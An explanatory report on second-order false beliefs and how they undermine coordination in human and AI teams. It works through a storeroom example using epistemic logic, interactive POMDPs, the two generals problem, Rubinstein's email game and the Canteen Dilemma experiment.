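# Second-order false beliefs and coordination in multi-agent and human-AI teams

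## What is a second-order false belief?

A second-order false belief is a mistaken belief about what someone else believes. Psychologists began testing children's grasp of such beliefs in 1985. People who build AI agents and robots are now interested in them too, because team members act on what they think their teammates believe, and they can be mistaken about this even when everyone knows the facts.

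Ana and Ben work in a storeroom, and both see a colleague put a spare part on shelf A. After Ben leaves, Ana moves the part to shelf B. Ben sees her do it through a window, but Ana does not notice him. When he comes back, both of them know that the part is on shelf B, but Ana thinks that Ben thinks it is on shelf A.

Only Ana has a false belief in this story, and it is about Ben. The plot comes from developmental psychology. In the version in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017), a girl hides her brother's chocolate without noticing that he is watching through a window.

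### Theory of mind and orders of belief

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend and to use this to predict what they will do. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called such attributions a theory because nobody can observe a mental state directly and because the attributions yield predictions about behaviour. Ana, for example, cannot see Ben's belief, so she infers it from where he was when the part moved, and she can then predict which shelf he will walk to.

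Premack and Woodruff deliberately left open whether the chimpanzee's attributions were accurate. On their definition, Ana is using a theory of mind even though she is wrong about Ben. They also set aside what they called embedded inferences, such as "Mary knows that John thinks he will win", remarking that about four steps of embedding make people uncomfortable. Ana's mistake is an embedded inference of this kind.

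A first-order belief is a belief about the world, and it is false when it does not match how things are. A second-order belief is a belief about someone's belief, and it is false when that person does not believe what is attributed to them. Suppose Ben sees through a window that a part has been moved from shelf A to shelf B, but Ana thinks he still believes it is on shelf A. Ana's second-order belief is false. If Ben had missed the move, he would have had a false first-order belief about where the part was, and Ana's belief about him would have been true. The part is on shelf B in both cases, so checking Ana's belief requires finding out what Ben believes.

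### Holding one and recognising one

Ana holds a second-order false belief, and Ben or a reader of the story may recognise that she holds it. People often use the phrase "second-order false-belief reasoning" for both holding such a belief and recognising that someone else holds one, although the two require different amounts of reasoning.

Ana reasons that Ben saw the part on shelf A and was out of the room when it moved, so he still thinks it is there. She needs only first-order theory of mind to reach this mistaken conclusion, because she is modelling only what Ben believes about the shelves.

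Ben has more to do, because he must work out what Ana saw, notice that she did not see him, and then follow her reasoning about him. Reasoning about what one agent thinks another agent thinks is second-order theory of mind, and an observer or partner needs it to see that Ana has gone wrong. Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya (2016), in *Second-order false-belief tasks*, show exactly how reasoning like Ben's relates to reasoning like Ana's. They analyse a story about two dolls, in which Anne moves Sally's marble and Sally secretly peeks through a keyhole. Anne reasons about Sally using what they call a principle of inertia, which says that a person's belief persists unless the person gets information to the contrary. A child follows the same steps in the simpler version of the task, where Sally does not peek and the child has to say where she will look. In the harder version, the child has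 to reproduce Anne's reasoning as part of their own reasoning about Anne. When Braüner and colleagues write both solutions as formal proofs, the proof for the harder task contains the whole proof for the simpler one.

Ana need not have reasoned badly. Inertia is a sensible rule and she applied it correctly, but she also assumed that someone outside the room does not see what happens in it. Bolander (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, dealt with the same assumption when he translated the Sally and Anne story into logic. His first version stipulated that Sally did not notice the marble being moved, so she would have ended up with a false belief even if she had never left the room. He fixed this by letting Sally observe the move whenever she is present, and he also gave a version in which a separate proposition determines who is watching whom. Ana is in effect using the rule about presence, which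 fails when someone outside can see in through a window. Seeing Ben at the window would have helped her much more than reasoning better about his mind.

Only someone who thinks about Ben's beliefs can make Ana's mistake. Ben may not recognise the mistake. He can know exactly where the part is without considering what Ana thinks he knows. Or he may wrongly assume that she saw him at the window, and so have a false belief about what she thinks he knows, which is one level higher than hers.

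### Variations on the story

Such beliefs can arise without anyone hiding or spying. Suppose a third colleague moves the part from shelf A to shelf B, then tells Ana and Ben separately. Each now knows where the part is but may still think the other believes it is on shelf A. If both think this, each has a second-order false belief. Braüner and colleagues compared the four best-known test stories and found this symmetrical pattern in two of them. The other two involve deception, in the broad sense that one character doesn't know what the other has found out.

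Ana can also have a second-order false belief by overestimating what Ben knows, rather than underestimating it as in the earlier example. Suppose she moves the part from shelf A to shelf B and leaves Ben a note, which he never reads. She thinks he believes the part is on shelf B, but he still believes it is on shelf A.

The standard test stories leave out this second direction. Braüner and colleagues observe that in all four, the person with the mistaken belief attributes to the partner a belief she knows is false, as Ana does when she supposes that Ben thinks the part is on shelf A. They add that it seems hard to build a working test without this feature. This may be because, in the unread note case, the right answer to "Where does Ana think Ben thinks the part is?" would be shelf B, where the part actually is, so a child who merely reported its location would pass. For a team, the unread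 note is at least as worrying as the window case, so the standard stories test only part of what a teammate may need to notice.

### False, uncertain or missing

In Bolander's logical model, what people believe depends on which situations they consider possible. Sally has a false belief about the marble because the only situation she considers possible is one where it is in the basket, and it is actually somewhere else. The model also covers beliefs about other people's beliefs, as when Ana considers possible only situations in which Ben thinks the part is on shelf A.

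Suppose Ana had heard footsteps near the window. She might then leave open whether Ben saw her. She would be uncertain about his belief but not mistaken, since the truth would still be among the possibilities she allows. Or she might have been too busy to think about Ben at all, in which case she would have no second-order belief. Models of this kind cannot distinguish this missing belief from uncertainty, because an agent in them either rules a possibility out or leaves it open.

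These differences can affect whether Ana asks Ben what he saw. She has a reason to ask if she is uncertain, but she won't see one if she has a false belief, because she thinks the question is already settled.

Ordinary language doesn't separate these cases, because "Ana does not know that Ben knows" is true in all of them. Some formal tests don't separate them either. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets teams of AI agents household tasks with goals that include conditions on knowledge, for example that one agent knows that another knows that a bowl is on the table. This condition fails if the first agent falsely believes that its partner doesn't know about the bowl, but also if it has no view on the matter. An unmet condition therefore shows that the first agent lacks the required knowledge, but a further check is needed to find out whether a false belief is the cause.

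### How the orders are counted

The order of a belief is one higher than the order of theory of mind needed to form it. The order of a belief includes the person who holds it, so "Ana thinks Ben thinks the part is on shelf A" is a second-order belief. The order of theory of mind counts only the minds that the reasoner models, one inside another, so Ana can form this belief with first-order theory of mind. Ben's insight has three layers (Ben thinks that Ana thinks that Ben thinks the part is on shelf A), so it is a third-order belief and takes second-order theory of mind. This report follows both conventions from here on.

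Some papers count orders differently. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) counts the reasoner's own mental state as the first order, so an inference about someone else's thought is already second-order. Its sixth-order statements are fifth-order by the rule above. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale of "depth of mentalising" on which a reasoner who models a partner, but not the partner's view of the reasoner, is at level 0.

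Juneja and colleagues count nested statements of knowledge in a planning goal. They define a goal with nesting depth *d* as requiring theory of mind of order *d* − 1, which agrees with the rule used here. But their overview of task types numbers the same patterns by *d*, so a reader comparing scores can easily be off by one, even within their paper.

Researchers who study games count steps of strategic reasoning. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, predicts the partner's action on that basis and chooses the action that best fits the prediction. In general, an order-*k* agent assumes that its partner is order *k* − 1. This matches this report's numbering, but what Mu and colleagues call a second-order belief is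 a prediction of the partner's action. That prediction can be wrong because the partner reasons to a different depth, even if no agent is mistaken about what any agent knows.

| Who counts | Ana works out where Ben thinks the part is | Ben works out where Ana thinks he thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Convention used from here on | first order | second order |
| Street and colleagues | second order | third order |
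| Wagner and colleagues | level 0 | level 1 |
| Juneja and colleagues, definition | first order | second order |
| Juneja and colleagues, overview of tasks | order 2 | order 3 |
| Mu and colleagues, for predicted actions | order 1 | order 2 |

Test designers most often count the beliefs that a question names, but that count can exceed the number of perspectives needed to answer it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", which names four layers of belief. If all four people watched the cake's last move and knew that the others were watching, the question can be answered from that shared event alone, without keeping four perspectives apart.

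They therefore propose a measure they call effective order. Starting with the outermost person, they extend the chain one believer at a time, find the latest event that determines the belief at each step, and count the distinct events. In the storeroom, Ana's move determines where she thinks the part is. The earlier moment when she and Ben both saw it on shelf A determines where she thinks Ben thinks it is. These are two events, so the question has an effective order of two. If Ben had stayed in the room in plain view, the move would have determined both beliefs, and the same question would have had an effective order of one.

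### Why a shared goal is not enough

Ana and Ben are on the same side, so neither has a motive to mislead the other, but this doesn't tell them what the other is about to do. Mu and colleagues study the purely cooperative case, in which both agents receive the same reward, and point out that there may be several equally good ways to act together. The agents still have to settle on the same one, which is hard if they cannot communicate and have no prior agreement. In their example, two cars meet on a narrow road. Both drivers want to avoid a crash, but they swerve to the same side and collide. This is miscoordination, in which agents who want the same result choose incompatible actions.

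Each agent in such a situation has to predict a partner who is also predicting them. Suppose the spare part takes two people to lift and the storeroom is too noisy for talk. Ana wants to be wherever Ben goes, and she expects him to go to shelf A, so she has a reason to meet him there. Ben knows the part is on shelf B. If he considers only that, he goes to shelf B and waits. If he also recognises what Ana believes about him, he can predict that she will go to shelf A, and fetch her from there.

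## How can teammates who both know the facts still fail to coordinate?

Suppose the new part, now on shelf B, is worth 4 to the team, and an older part that never left shelf A is worth 2. Ana and Ben must each choose a shelf without talking. Either part takes two people to lift, so they get nothing if they choose different shelves. *I Know You Don't Know I Know* (Grueneisen, Wyman and Tomasello, 2015) describes a box game with the same structure, played by pairs of six-year-olds.

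| | Ben goes to A | Ben goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes to A | 2 | 0 |
| Ana goes to B | 0 | 4 |

Let *p* be the probability Ana gives to Ben going to A. She can expect 2*p* if she goes to A and 4(1 − *p*) if she goes to B. Going to A is better when 2*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3.

Ana thinks Ben missed the move and still believes that both parts are on shelf A and that shelf B is empty. She therefore puts *p* close to 1 and goes to A, expecting 2. Ben knows the new part is on B and goes there, so they get 0.

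Ana chose correctly given what she believes. She gave up the better part to coordinate with a partner she thought was misinformed. She would have gone to B if she had thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that Ben had seen the move, assuming he would then go there too. They would also have got 4 if she had ignored his beliefs and walked to the new part.

### What Ben can do

Ben faces the same calculation with the roles reversed. If he realises that Ana expects him at A, he can meet her there and rescue 2.

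He has to be fairly sure of this, though. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that she didn't notice him at the window and a 40% chance that she did, in which case she will go to B. Going to A is then worth 1.2 to him on average, and going to B is worth 1.6. He should go to B, even though he thinks there is a 60% chance that they will miss each other.

If they can talk, Ben only has to say "I saw you move it". Ana already knew which shelf the part was on, so the message changes only what she believes about Ben. Her *p* drops towards 0, both go to B, and they get 4. This assumes they speak face to face, so each can see that the other has understood. A text message that might not arrive would leave some doubt. The message raises their payoff by 2 if they would otherwise have met at A, and by 4 if they would have missed each other.

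### The storeroom as three possible worlds

Logicians use the term "possible worlds" for the situations that people may consider possible. Describing the storeroom takes three. In w1, the actual world, the part is on B and Ben saw the move. In w2, the part is on B and Ben did not see the move. In w3, the part is still on A.

The next step is to write down, for each world, which worlds each person would consider possible if that world were the actual one.

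| If the actual world were | Ana would consider possible | Ben would consider possible |
|---|---|---|
| w1: part on B, Ben saw | only w2 | only w1 |
| w2: part on B, Ben did not see | only w2 | only w3 |
| w3: part on A | only w3 | only w3 |

A person believes whatever is true in every world they consider possible. We can find a nested belief by starting at w1 and using the table once for each person named, outermost first. To find what Ana thinks Ben thinks, we use Ana's column to go from w1 to w2, then Ben's column to go from w2 to w3. The part is on A in w3, so Ana thinks that Ben thinks the part is on A.

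| Belief | Worlds visited after w1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana thinks the part is on B | w2 | yes |
| Ben thinks the part is on B | w1 | yes |
| Ana thinks Ben thinks it is on A | w2, w3 | no |
| Ben thinks Ana thinks it is on B | w1, w2 | yes |
| Ben thinks Ana thinks Ben thinks it is on A | w1, w2, w3 | yes |
| Ana thinks Ben thinks Ana thinks it is on A | w2, w3, w3 | no |

The last row shows why Ana is so confident that Ben will go to A. She thinks he doesn't know that she has moved anything, so she expects him to assume that she will go to A too.

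In this model, Ben fully understands Ana's mistake. If he instead wrongly thought that she saw him at the window, the model would need a fourth world, in which the part is on B, Ben saw the move, and both of them know all this. From w1, Ben would consider only that fourth world possible, so he would expect Ana at B and go there without suspecting a problem.

### How events produce these beliefs

Filling in the table by hand requires already knowing who is wrong about what. Dynamic epistemic logic can be used to work that out from the events. It represents the situation as a set of possible worlds and what happens as a similar set of possible events, then combines the two by a fixed rule called the product update. Bolander works through the chocolate story this way, and the storeroom example follows the same steps.

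Just before the move, the part is on shelf A, and there are two worlds to consider. In u1, the actual world, Ben is watching through the window, and in u2 he is not. In either world, Ben knows which one he is in, but Ana considers only u2 possible.

There are also two possible events, "Ana moves the part to B" and "nothing happens". Ana knows what she is doing, so when she moves the part, she considers only that event possible. In worlds where Ben is watching, he sees the move, and in worlds where he isn't, he thinks nothing has happened.

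The product update pairs worlds with events:

- u1 with the move gives w1, where the part is on B and Ben saw.
- u2 with the move gives w2, where the part is on B and Ben did not see.
- u2 with nothing happening gives w3, where the part is still on A.

We can leave out the fourth pair, u1 with nothing happening, because nobody's beliefs lead to it. In any pair, a person considers another pair possible if they considered its world possible before the event and think its event is the one that occurred. In w1, Ana already thought she was in u2, and she knows she moved the part, so she considers only w2 possible. In w2, Ben isn't watching and thinks nothing has happened, so he considers only w3 possible. This matches the table above.

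The calculation also shows that before the part was moved, Ana was wrong only about whether Ben was watching. Because of that mistake, moving the part gave her a false belief about what he believed. An event can have this effect without moving anything. Braüner and colleagues point out that in two of the four standard test stories, only someone's belief changes.

Bolander's rule that people see an event only if they are watching also keeps the description short. A standard description of an action specifies in advance what each person takes to be happening, so whoever writes one for this move must already have worked out that Ana will be wrong about Ben. Bolander proved that such a description needs at least three events to lead from the situation before the move to the one after it. For *n* agents it needs 2^(*n*−1) + 1 events, which is 513 for a team of ten, whereas Bolander's needs two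 for a team of any size.

People can also miss things that happen in front of them. Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025) extend the logic to cover this in *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)*. In their account, someone who isn't attending to part of an event mistakes the event for one without that part. Their example is Ann, who reads a job applicant's CV and takes in the publications but not the contributions to diversity, while believing that she and everyone else will attend to all of it. In the storeroom, Ben might be standing next to Ana, looking at his phone, when she moves the part. She would assume he saw it and overestimate what he knows.

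A machine can do this calculation because it is mechanical. Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, implement it on a humanoid robot that reasons about first-order and higher-order beliefs. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use it for planning, to help a robot coordinate with people by taking their perspective, without an explicit agreement. Ben does much the same when he works out that Ana will be at A.

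The logic can also provide correct answers for checking language models' reasoning about beliefs. In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 stories, used the logic to compute the correct beliefs after every event, and trained a checker on the results to score each step of a model's reasoning. They then had small language models attempt each question many times and used the checker's scores to choose the answer. On questions with two layers of belief, the accuracy of Llama3.2-3B rose from 43.2% to 82.5%. The training stories and these test stories came from the same generator, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of stories.

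The message that corrects Ana's false belief is harder to model than the belief itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* treats the public announcement as the most basic action that changes a model. In its simplest form, everyone discards the worlds where the announced statement is false. "Ben saw the move" is false in w2, the only world Ana considers possible, so the announcement leaves her with no possible worlds. By the rule for belief, she would then believe every statement, including contradictions.

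Bolander notes that revising a false belief requires a different kind of model, a plausibility model, which ranks worlds by how plausible each person finds them. People believe what is true in the worlds they find most plausible. Ana can then consider w1 very unlikely without ruling it out, and switch to believing it is the actual world when Ben speaks.

### Adding probabilities

Ana's choice depended on whether *p* was above 2/3, but the possible worlds have no probabilities attached. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced a probabilistic counterpart, the interactive POMDP.

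A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to describe an agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent gives each possible state a probability, revises these probabilities after each action and observation, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward over time. A POMDP treats any other agents as noise in the environment. The interactive version adds a model of the other agent to the state. That model covers what the other agent believes, wants, can do and can observe. If the other agent is rational, the model also predicts its action.

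The other agent's beliefs may concern the first agent, so the models nest. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build them up from the bottom:

IS₀ = S, and ISₗ = S × Mₗ₋₁

Here S is the set of physical states, Mₗ₋₁ is the set of models of the other agent up to one level down, and ISₗ is the set of things an agent at level *l* has beliefs about. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the shelves. Ana is at level 1, so she has beliefs about pairs such as "the part is on B, and Ben is nearly certain it is on A". To understand her, Ben must be at level 2, where his model of Ana includes her model of him. These levels match the orders of theory of mind described earlier.

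Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents can neither see nor directly alter each other's models, so Ana can revise her view of Ben only through what she observes. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that he saw the move, and then she notices him glance at shelf B. If he would glance there 90% of the time after seeing the move and 5% of the time otherwise, her estimate of the chance that he saw it rises to about 49%. Her *p* falls to about 51%, which is below 2/3, so she goes to B. If she had started at exactly 0%, no glance could have changed her estimate.

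This detail requires a lot of computation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that if an agent considers *M* models at each level, solving a problem at level *l* takes on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about ten POMDPs at Ana's level and a hundred at Ben's. Each is already hard to solve, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP exactly when there is no limit on how far ahead the agent must plan. *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012) adds that the work also grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead and the complexity of the world. Random sampling helps with some of this, but the paper identifies no effective way to deal with the branching of possible future actions and observations.

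Even writing the beliefs down becomes difficult. Ben's confidence that the part is on A is a single number. Ana's belief about that number is a curve showing how likely she thinks each value is, and Ben's belief about her belief is a distribution over possible curves. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) shows that there may be no limit on how many numbers it takes to describe such a belief, so a program has to restrict the curves it considers.

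The three-world model of the storeroom can be used to check nested beliefs at any depth, but the result is only a yes or no. An interactive POMDP gives probabilities and can be used to choose actions, but it represents nested beliefs only to a chosen depth, so an agent using one may mispredict a partner who reasons more deeply.

### Four kinds of failure

Going to the wrong shelf is one of several ways a second-order false belief can hurt a team. We can sort these failures by what the mistaken person does.

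Teammates can fail to coordinate when one withholds information because they wrongly think the other already has it. Ana thinks Ben has read her note, so she doesn't tell him that the part has moved, and he goes to the old shelf. Withholding can also hurt when both know where the part is. Suppose Ben watched through the window as Ana moved it, and wrongly thinks she saw him. He then doesn't tell her "I saw you move it", the one sentence that would have got them the payoff of 4.

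A teammate may repeat what the partner already knows. Ana thinks Ben missed the move, so she explains it to him when he comes back. This usually only wastes time, though on a busy radio channel it might crowd out something he needs to hear. It can also help, because once she has told him, she no longer thinks he is misinformed. Teachers are prone to both withholding and repeating information. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) describes an AI learner built on an interactive POMDP. A person teaching it may stop too early if they overestimate what it has learned, or carry on too long if they underestimate it.

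Ana is **accommodating a belief her partner does not hold** when she goes to A for Ben's sake. This is easy to misdiagnose, because a colleague who finds her waiting there may assume she doesn't know that the part has moved. If the colleague tells her it is on B, she stays where she is, because she already knows that and needs to be told that Ben knows it too.

Teammates who both know the facts can still fail to coordinate if one misreads the other's action. Suppose Ana wrongly thinks Ben believes the new part is on shelf A. When she sees him walk towards shelf B, she decides he must be fetching the ladder and waits for him at A. His walk was good evidence against her belief about him, but she used that belief to interpret it. An agent can also misread its partner because it can't reliably perceive what the partner does. In a game that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use as a test, a tiger is behind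 one of two doors, and its position is reset at random whenever either agent opens a door. An agent can tell that its partner has opened a door only from a creak, which it hears correctly nine times in ten. If it misses the creak, it keeps trusting clues about where the tiger used to be.

### When two errors cancel

Two false beliefs can also offset each other. In the earlier case, a third colleague told Ana and Ben separately about the move. If each thinks the other hasn't heard, each goes to A to accommodate the other, so they meet there and get 2. They miss the better part, but neither has reason to suspect a mistake, because the other turned up where expected.

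Correcting only one of them can make things worse. If the colleague now tells Ben privately that Ana knows about the move, Ben will expect her at B and go there. Ana still goes to A, and their payoff falls from 2 to 0.

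## Is it enough that both know that both know?

Ben can fix Ana's mistake by texting her, "I saw you move it". Once she has read the text, both know that the new part is on shelf B, and both know that both know. But Ben can't tell whether she has read it. If the text got lost, she will still go to shelf A, so he wants a reply before he commits to shelf B. Ana then can't tell whether he has read her reply.

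### Shared knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is shared knowledge to depth 1 when everyone in a group knows it, and to depth 2 when everyone also knows that everyone knows it. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write E for "everyone knows" and build up the levels one at a time:

E¹φ = Eφ, and Eᵏ⁺¹φ = E(Eᵏφ)

For any fact φ, Eᵏφ means that φ is shared knowledge to depth *k*. The fact is common knowledge if Eᵏφ holds for every *k*. Some authors use other names for the lowest level, depth 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls it "mutual knowledge", and psychologists often speak of "private knowledge" when each person knows something but neither knows that the other does.

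Before Ben texts Ana, both know where the part is, but Ana doesn't know that Ben knows, so the location is shared knowledge only to depth 1. It reaches depth 2 when she reads his text and depth 3 when he reads her reply. Each further message that arrives adds one level.

We can get the same answer from the table of possible worlds. A fact has depth *k* if it holds in every world we can reach in *k* steps through the table, whichever person takes each step. One step from w1 leads to w1 or w2, and the part is on shelf B in both. Two steps can lead to w3, where it is on shelf A, so the fact that the part is on shelf B has depth 1 but not depth 2. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds after any number of steps.

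### Two generals and a messenger

Two generals are camped on hills above an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* traces this coordinated attack problem to Gray (1978) and treats the generals as one team with identical payoffs, playing against an environment that determines which messages arrive.

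Halpern and Moses prove that no number of delivered messages is enough. In their proof, a plan is safe if, whenever either general attacks, the other does too.

1. If no message arrives, one general has never heard of the attack, so they cannot safely attack.
2. Suppose *k* delivered messages are not enough for a safe attack, but *k* + 1 are. The general who sends the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the plan is safe, the other general must attack even if it did not arrive. The last message therefore makes no difference, and *k* messages are enough after all, which contradicts the assumption.

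*Common knowledge revisited* presents the general result as two theorems of Halpern and Moses. First, under any safe plan, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Second, when messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without any messages. A safe plan therefore never has the generals attack, even on a night when the messenger gets through every time. Safety is a severe standard here, since it rules out even a plan that would fail on one night in a million.

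### The electronic mail game

Accepting a small risk does not always solve the problem. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) imagined two players who normally do best if both choose a safe action. In unusual conditions, both would gain from choosing a risky action, but a player who chooses it alone loses more than each would gain if both chose it. Only one player learns that conditions are unusual. Her computer then automatically sends her partner a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

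Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the informed player's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had a 0.99% chance. The probability that her partner heard nothing is therefore 0.01/0.0199, or just over 50%. A partner who has heard nothing thinks conditions are probably normal and chooses the safe action. If she took the risk, she would be taking it alone more than half the time, so she should choose the safe action too.

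Suppose her message arrived, but her partner's confirmation has gone unanswered. He faces the same odds that it was lost. If it was, she will choose the safe action for the reason just given, so he should too. The same reasoning applies to each further message, so Rubinstein concluded that both players should choose the safe action however many messages get through.

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2025), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, illustrate the problem with two hikers who are climbing a mountain by different routes and have split their overnight equipment. Both see bad weather coming. Meeting at the base would be better than meeting at the top, but a hiker who goes on to the top alone will spend the night there without essential equipment. On Rubinstein's analysis, both should continue to the top, no matter how many texts they have exchanged about turning back.

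This conclusion depends on the stakes. Going to shelf B is worthwhile for Ana if there is even a one-in-three chance that Ben will go there. If she and Ben had automatic confirmations, the sender of an unanswered message would still think there was almost a 50% chance that it had arrived. That is high enough to justify going to shelf B if the other person goes there on receiving the message, so the chain of reasoning never starts.

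### The Canteen Dilemma

Rubinstein analysed his game without running an experiment. Bolander and colleagues designed a game with a similar structure, the Canteen Dilemma, and had people play it. In the game, two colleagues arrive at work by bus between 8:00 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time, so someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that the other arrives at 8:30 or 8:50. Both want to have coffee together in the canteen, but anyone arriving at 9:00 or later should go straight to the office. Without talking, each chooses the canteen or the office, then rates how certain they are that the other made the same choice.

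Online players started with $10 and paid a penalty each round. It depended on the outcome and on their stated certainty, which they gave on a five-point scale. These are the penalties for three of the five points:

| Outcome | Very uncertain | Somewhat certain | Very certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the canteen before 9:00 | $0.69 | $0.29 | $0.01 |
| Both in their offices | $1.39 | $0.58 | $0.02 |
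| Different places, or canteen at 9:00 or later | $1.39 | $2.77 | $9.21 |

If you arrive at 8:50, your colleague may arrive at 9:00 and have to go to the office. A mismatch carries a large penalty, so you should go to the office too. If you arrive at 8:40, you both have time for coffee, but a colleague who arrives at 8:50 will reason as you just did and go to the office, so you should go there too. The same reasoning makes coffee unsafe if you arrive at 8:30, then 8:20, and so on back to the earliest bus.

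Agreeing on a cut-off time would not remove the risk. If people go to the canteen before a certain time and to the office from then on, two colleagues who arrive on either side of that time will go to different places. A pair can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to the office. If they did this for ten rounds and said they were very certain each time, they would each keep $9.80.

The 680 online players kept an average of $2.36. More than half lost everything, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with money left. Two classes of AI students at the Technical University of Denmark played up to 30 rounds with an imaginary $30. They did somewhat better, though 18% of the 80 students in one class and 31% of the 42 in the other still lost everything.

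About 90% of players went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and about half did at 8:50. When both players in a pair arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 86% of the time. When one of them arrived at 8:50, almost half of the pairs went to different places. Players hardly changed their choices at these times as the rounds went on. Online players went to the canteen a little less often after a mismatch, but their later mismatches happened at earlier arrival times.

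After the game, Bolander and colleagues asked the players what time would have been safe for going to the canteen if they could have agreed on one beforehand. About three-quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% said no such time exists. They also asked whether it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00 when one arrived at 8:10, and 89% said it was.

This last answer is mistaken. Someone who arrives at 8:10 has to consider it possible that the colleague came at 8:20. A colleague who came at 8:20 would have to consider 8:30 possible, and three more steps lead to 9:00. The player knows that the colleague knows that the player knows that the colleague knows that both came before 9:00, but adding one more layer makes the statement false. Players who call this common knowledge overestimate what the two of them know. Ana made the same kind of mistake, several levels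 lower, when she assumed that Ben had read her note.

Some of the 89% may have meant less than this, because people often use "common knowledge" for anything widely known, and the question explained it as "that is, that you both arrived before 9:00". Someone could have said yes just because both players had arrived by then. The answers about a safe time are better evidence of a mistake, although some players may have meant only "safe enough".

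Bolander and colleagues also wanted to check that players' choices weren't simply due to a liking for coffee or doubt about whether their partners had seen the same rules. They read the rules of an abstract version aloud to 12 other students. Each player in a pair gets a card from 2 to 10, always one higher or lower than the partner's, and secretly picks a white stone worth $2 or a black one worth $1. They keep the stones only if the colours match and, for white, both cards are below 9. Otherwise they lose everything they have earned so far. Choices followed much the same pattern, though only about 20% chose white with an 8, the equivalent of arriving at 8:50. Most of these students also believed at first that some cut-off would be safe.

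### Was going to the canteen a mistake?

Bolander and colleagues suggest that people mistake a few levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge, and call this mistake the curse of shared knowledge. They also consider another explanation, that players see the problem but don't expect their partners to. Such a player should go by what partners actually do.

If a player arrives at 8:40, the colleague is equally likely to arrive at 8:30 or 8:50. At least 90% of people who arrived at 8:30 chose the canteen, as did about 50% of those who arrived at 8:50, so the chance of finding the colleague there is about 70%. A player who goes to the canteen and says "very uncertain" can expect to pay 0.7 × $0.69 + 0.3 × $1.39, or about $0.90. Going to the office with the same rating costs $1.39 whatever the colleague does, and a higher rating would cost more on average.

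The same calculation for other arrival times, using whichever certainty rating is cheapest, gives these expected penalties:

| Arrival time | Chance that the colleague goes to the canteen | Canteen | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | about 90% | $0.54 | $1.39 |
| 8:40 | about 70% | $0.90 | $1.39 |
| 8:50 | about 45% | $1.07 | $1.39 |

With typical partners, then, the canteen was the better choice even at 8:50, as long as the player reported being very uncertain. No player could have earned the $9.80 alone, because both players had to choose the office every time. A player who kept choosing the office in the hope that the partner would start doing the same would have lost at least $1.39 on every mismatch.

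The players were too confident. Most were highly confident about going to the canteen at 8:30 or earlier. At 8:30, a player who says "very certain" can expect to pay about $0.93, compared with $0.54 for a more modest rating.

The interviews with the card players support both explanations. One student worked out that any cut-off would keep moving down until everyone always chose black, but had still played white on low cards because they didn't expect a partner to think that many steps ahead. That expectation was usually right. Another student said that cards from two to five carried no risk, which is the mistake Bolander and colleagues have in mind.

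### Confidence without certainty

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Belief*, defined a condition that is weaker than common knowledge but often enough for coordination. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks its probability is at least *p*, everyone thinks there is at least probability *p* that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. Here *p* is a threshold that applies at every level, unlike the *p* in Ana's choice of shelf. They showed that a way of acting together that is stable under common knowledge remains nearly stable under common *p*-belief when *p* is close enough to 1.

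Suppose Ben sends Ana a single text, both know that 99% of texts arrive, and neither expects a confirmation. If the text arrives, Ana knows it did, Ben is 99% sure it did, Ana knows he is 99% sure, and so on. Its arrival is then common 0.99-belief. If Ben goes to shelf B after sending the text and Ana goes there after reading it, they will miss each other only 1% of the time.

In the electronic mail game, dozens of messages may get through, but whoever sent the last one thinks there is about an even chance it got lost. The players have many levels of shared knowledge, yet they are less confident than Ana and Ben are after one text. The computers always confirm what they receive, so silence is a sign that something got lost. Ben isn't expecting a reply, so he learns nothing from not getting one.

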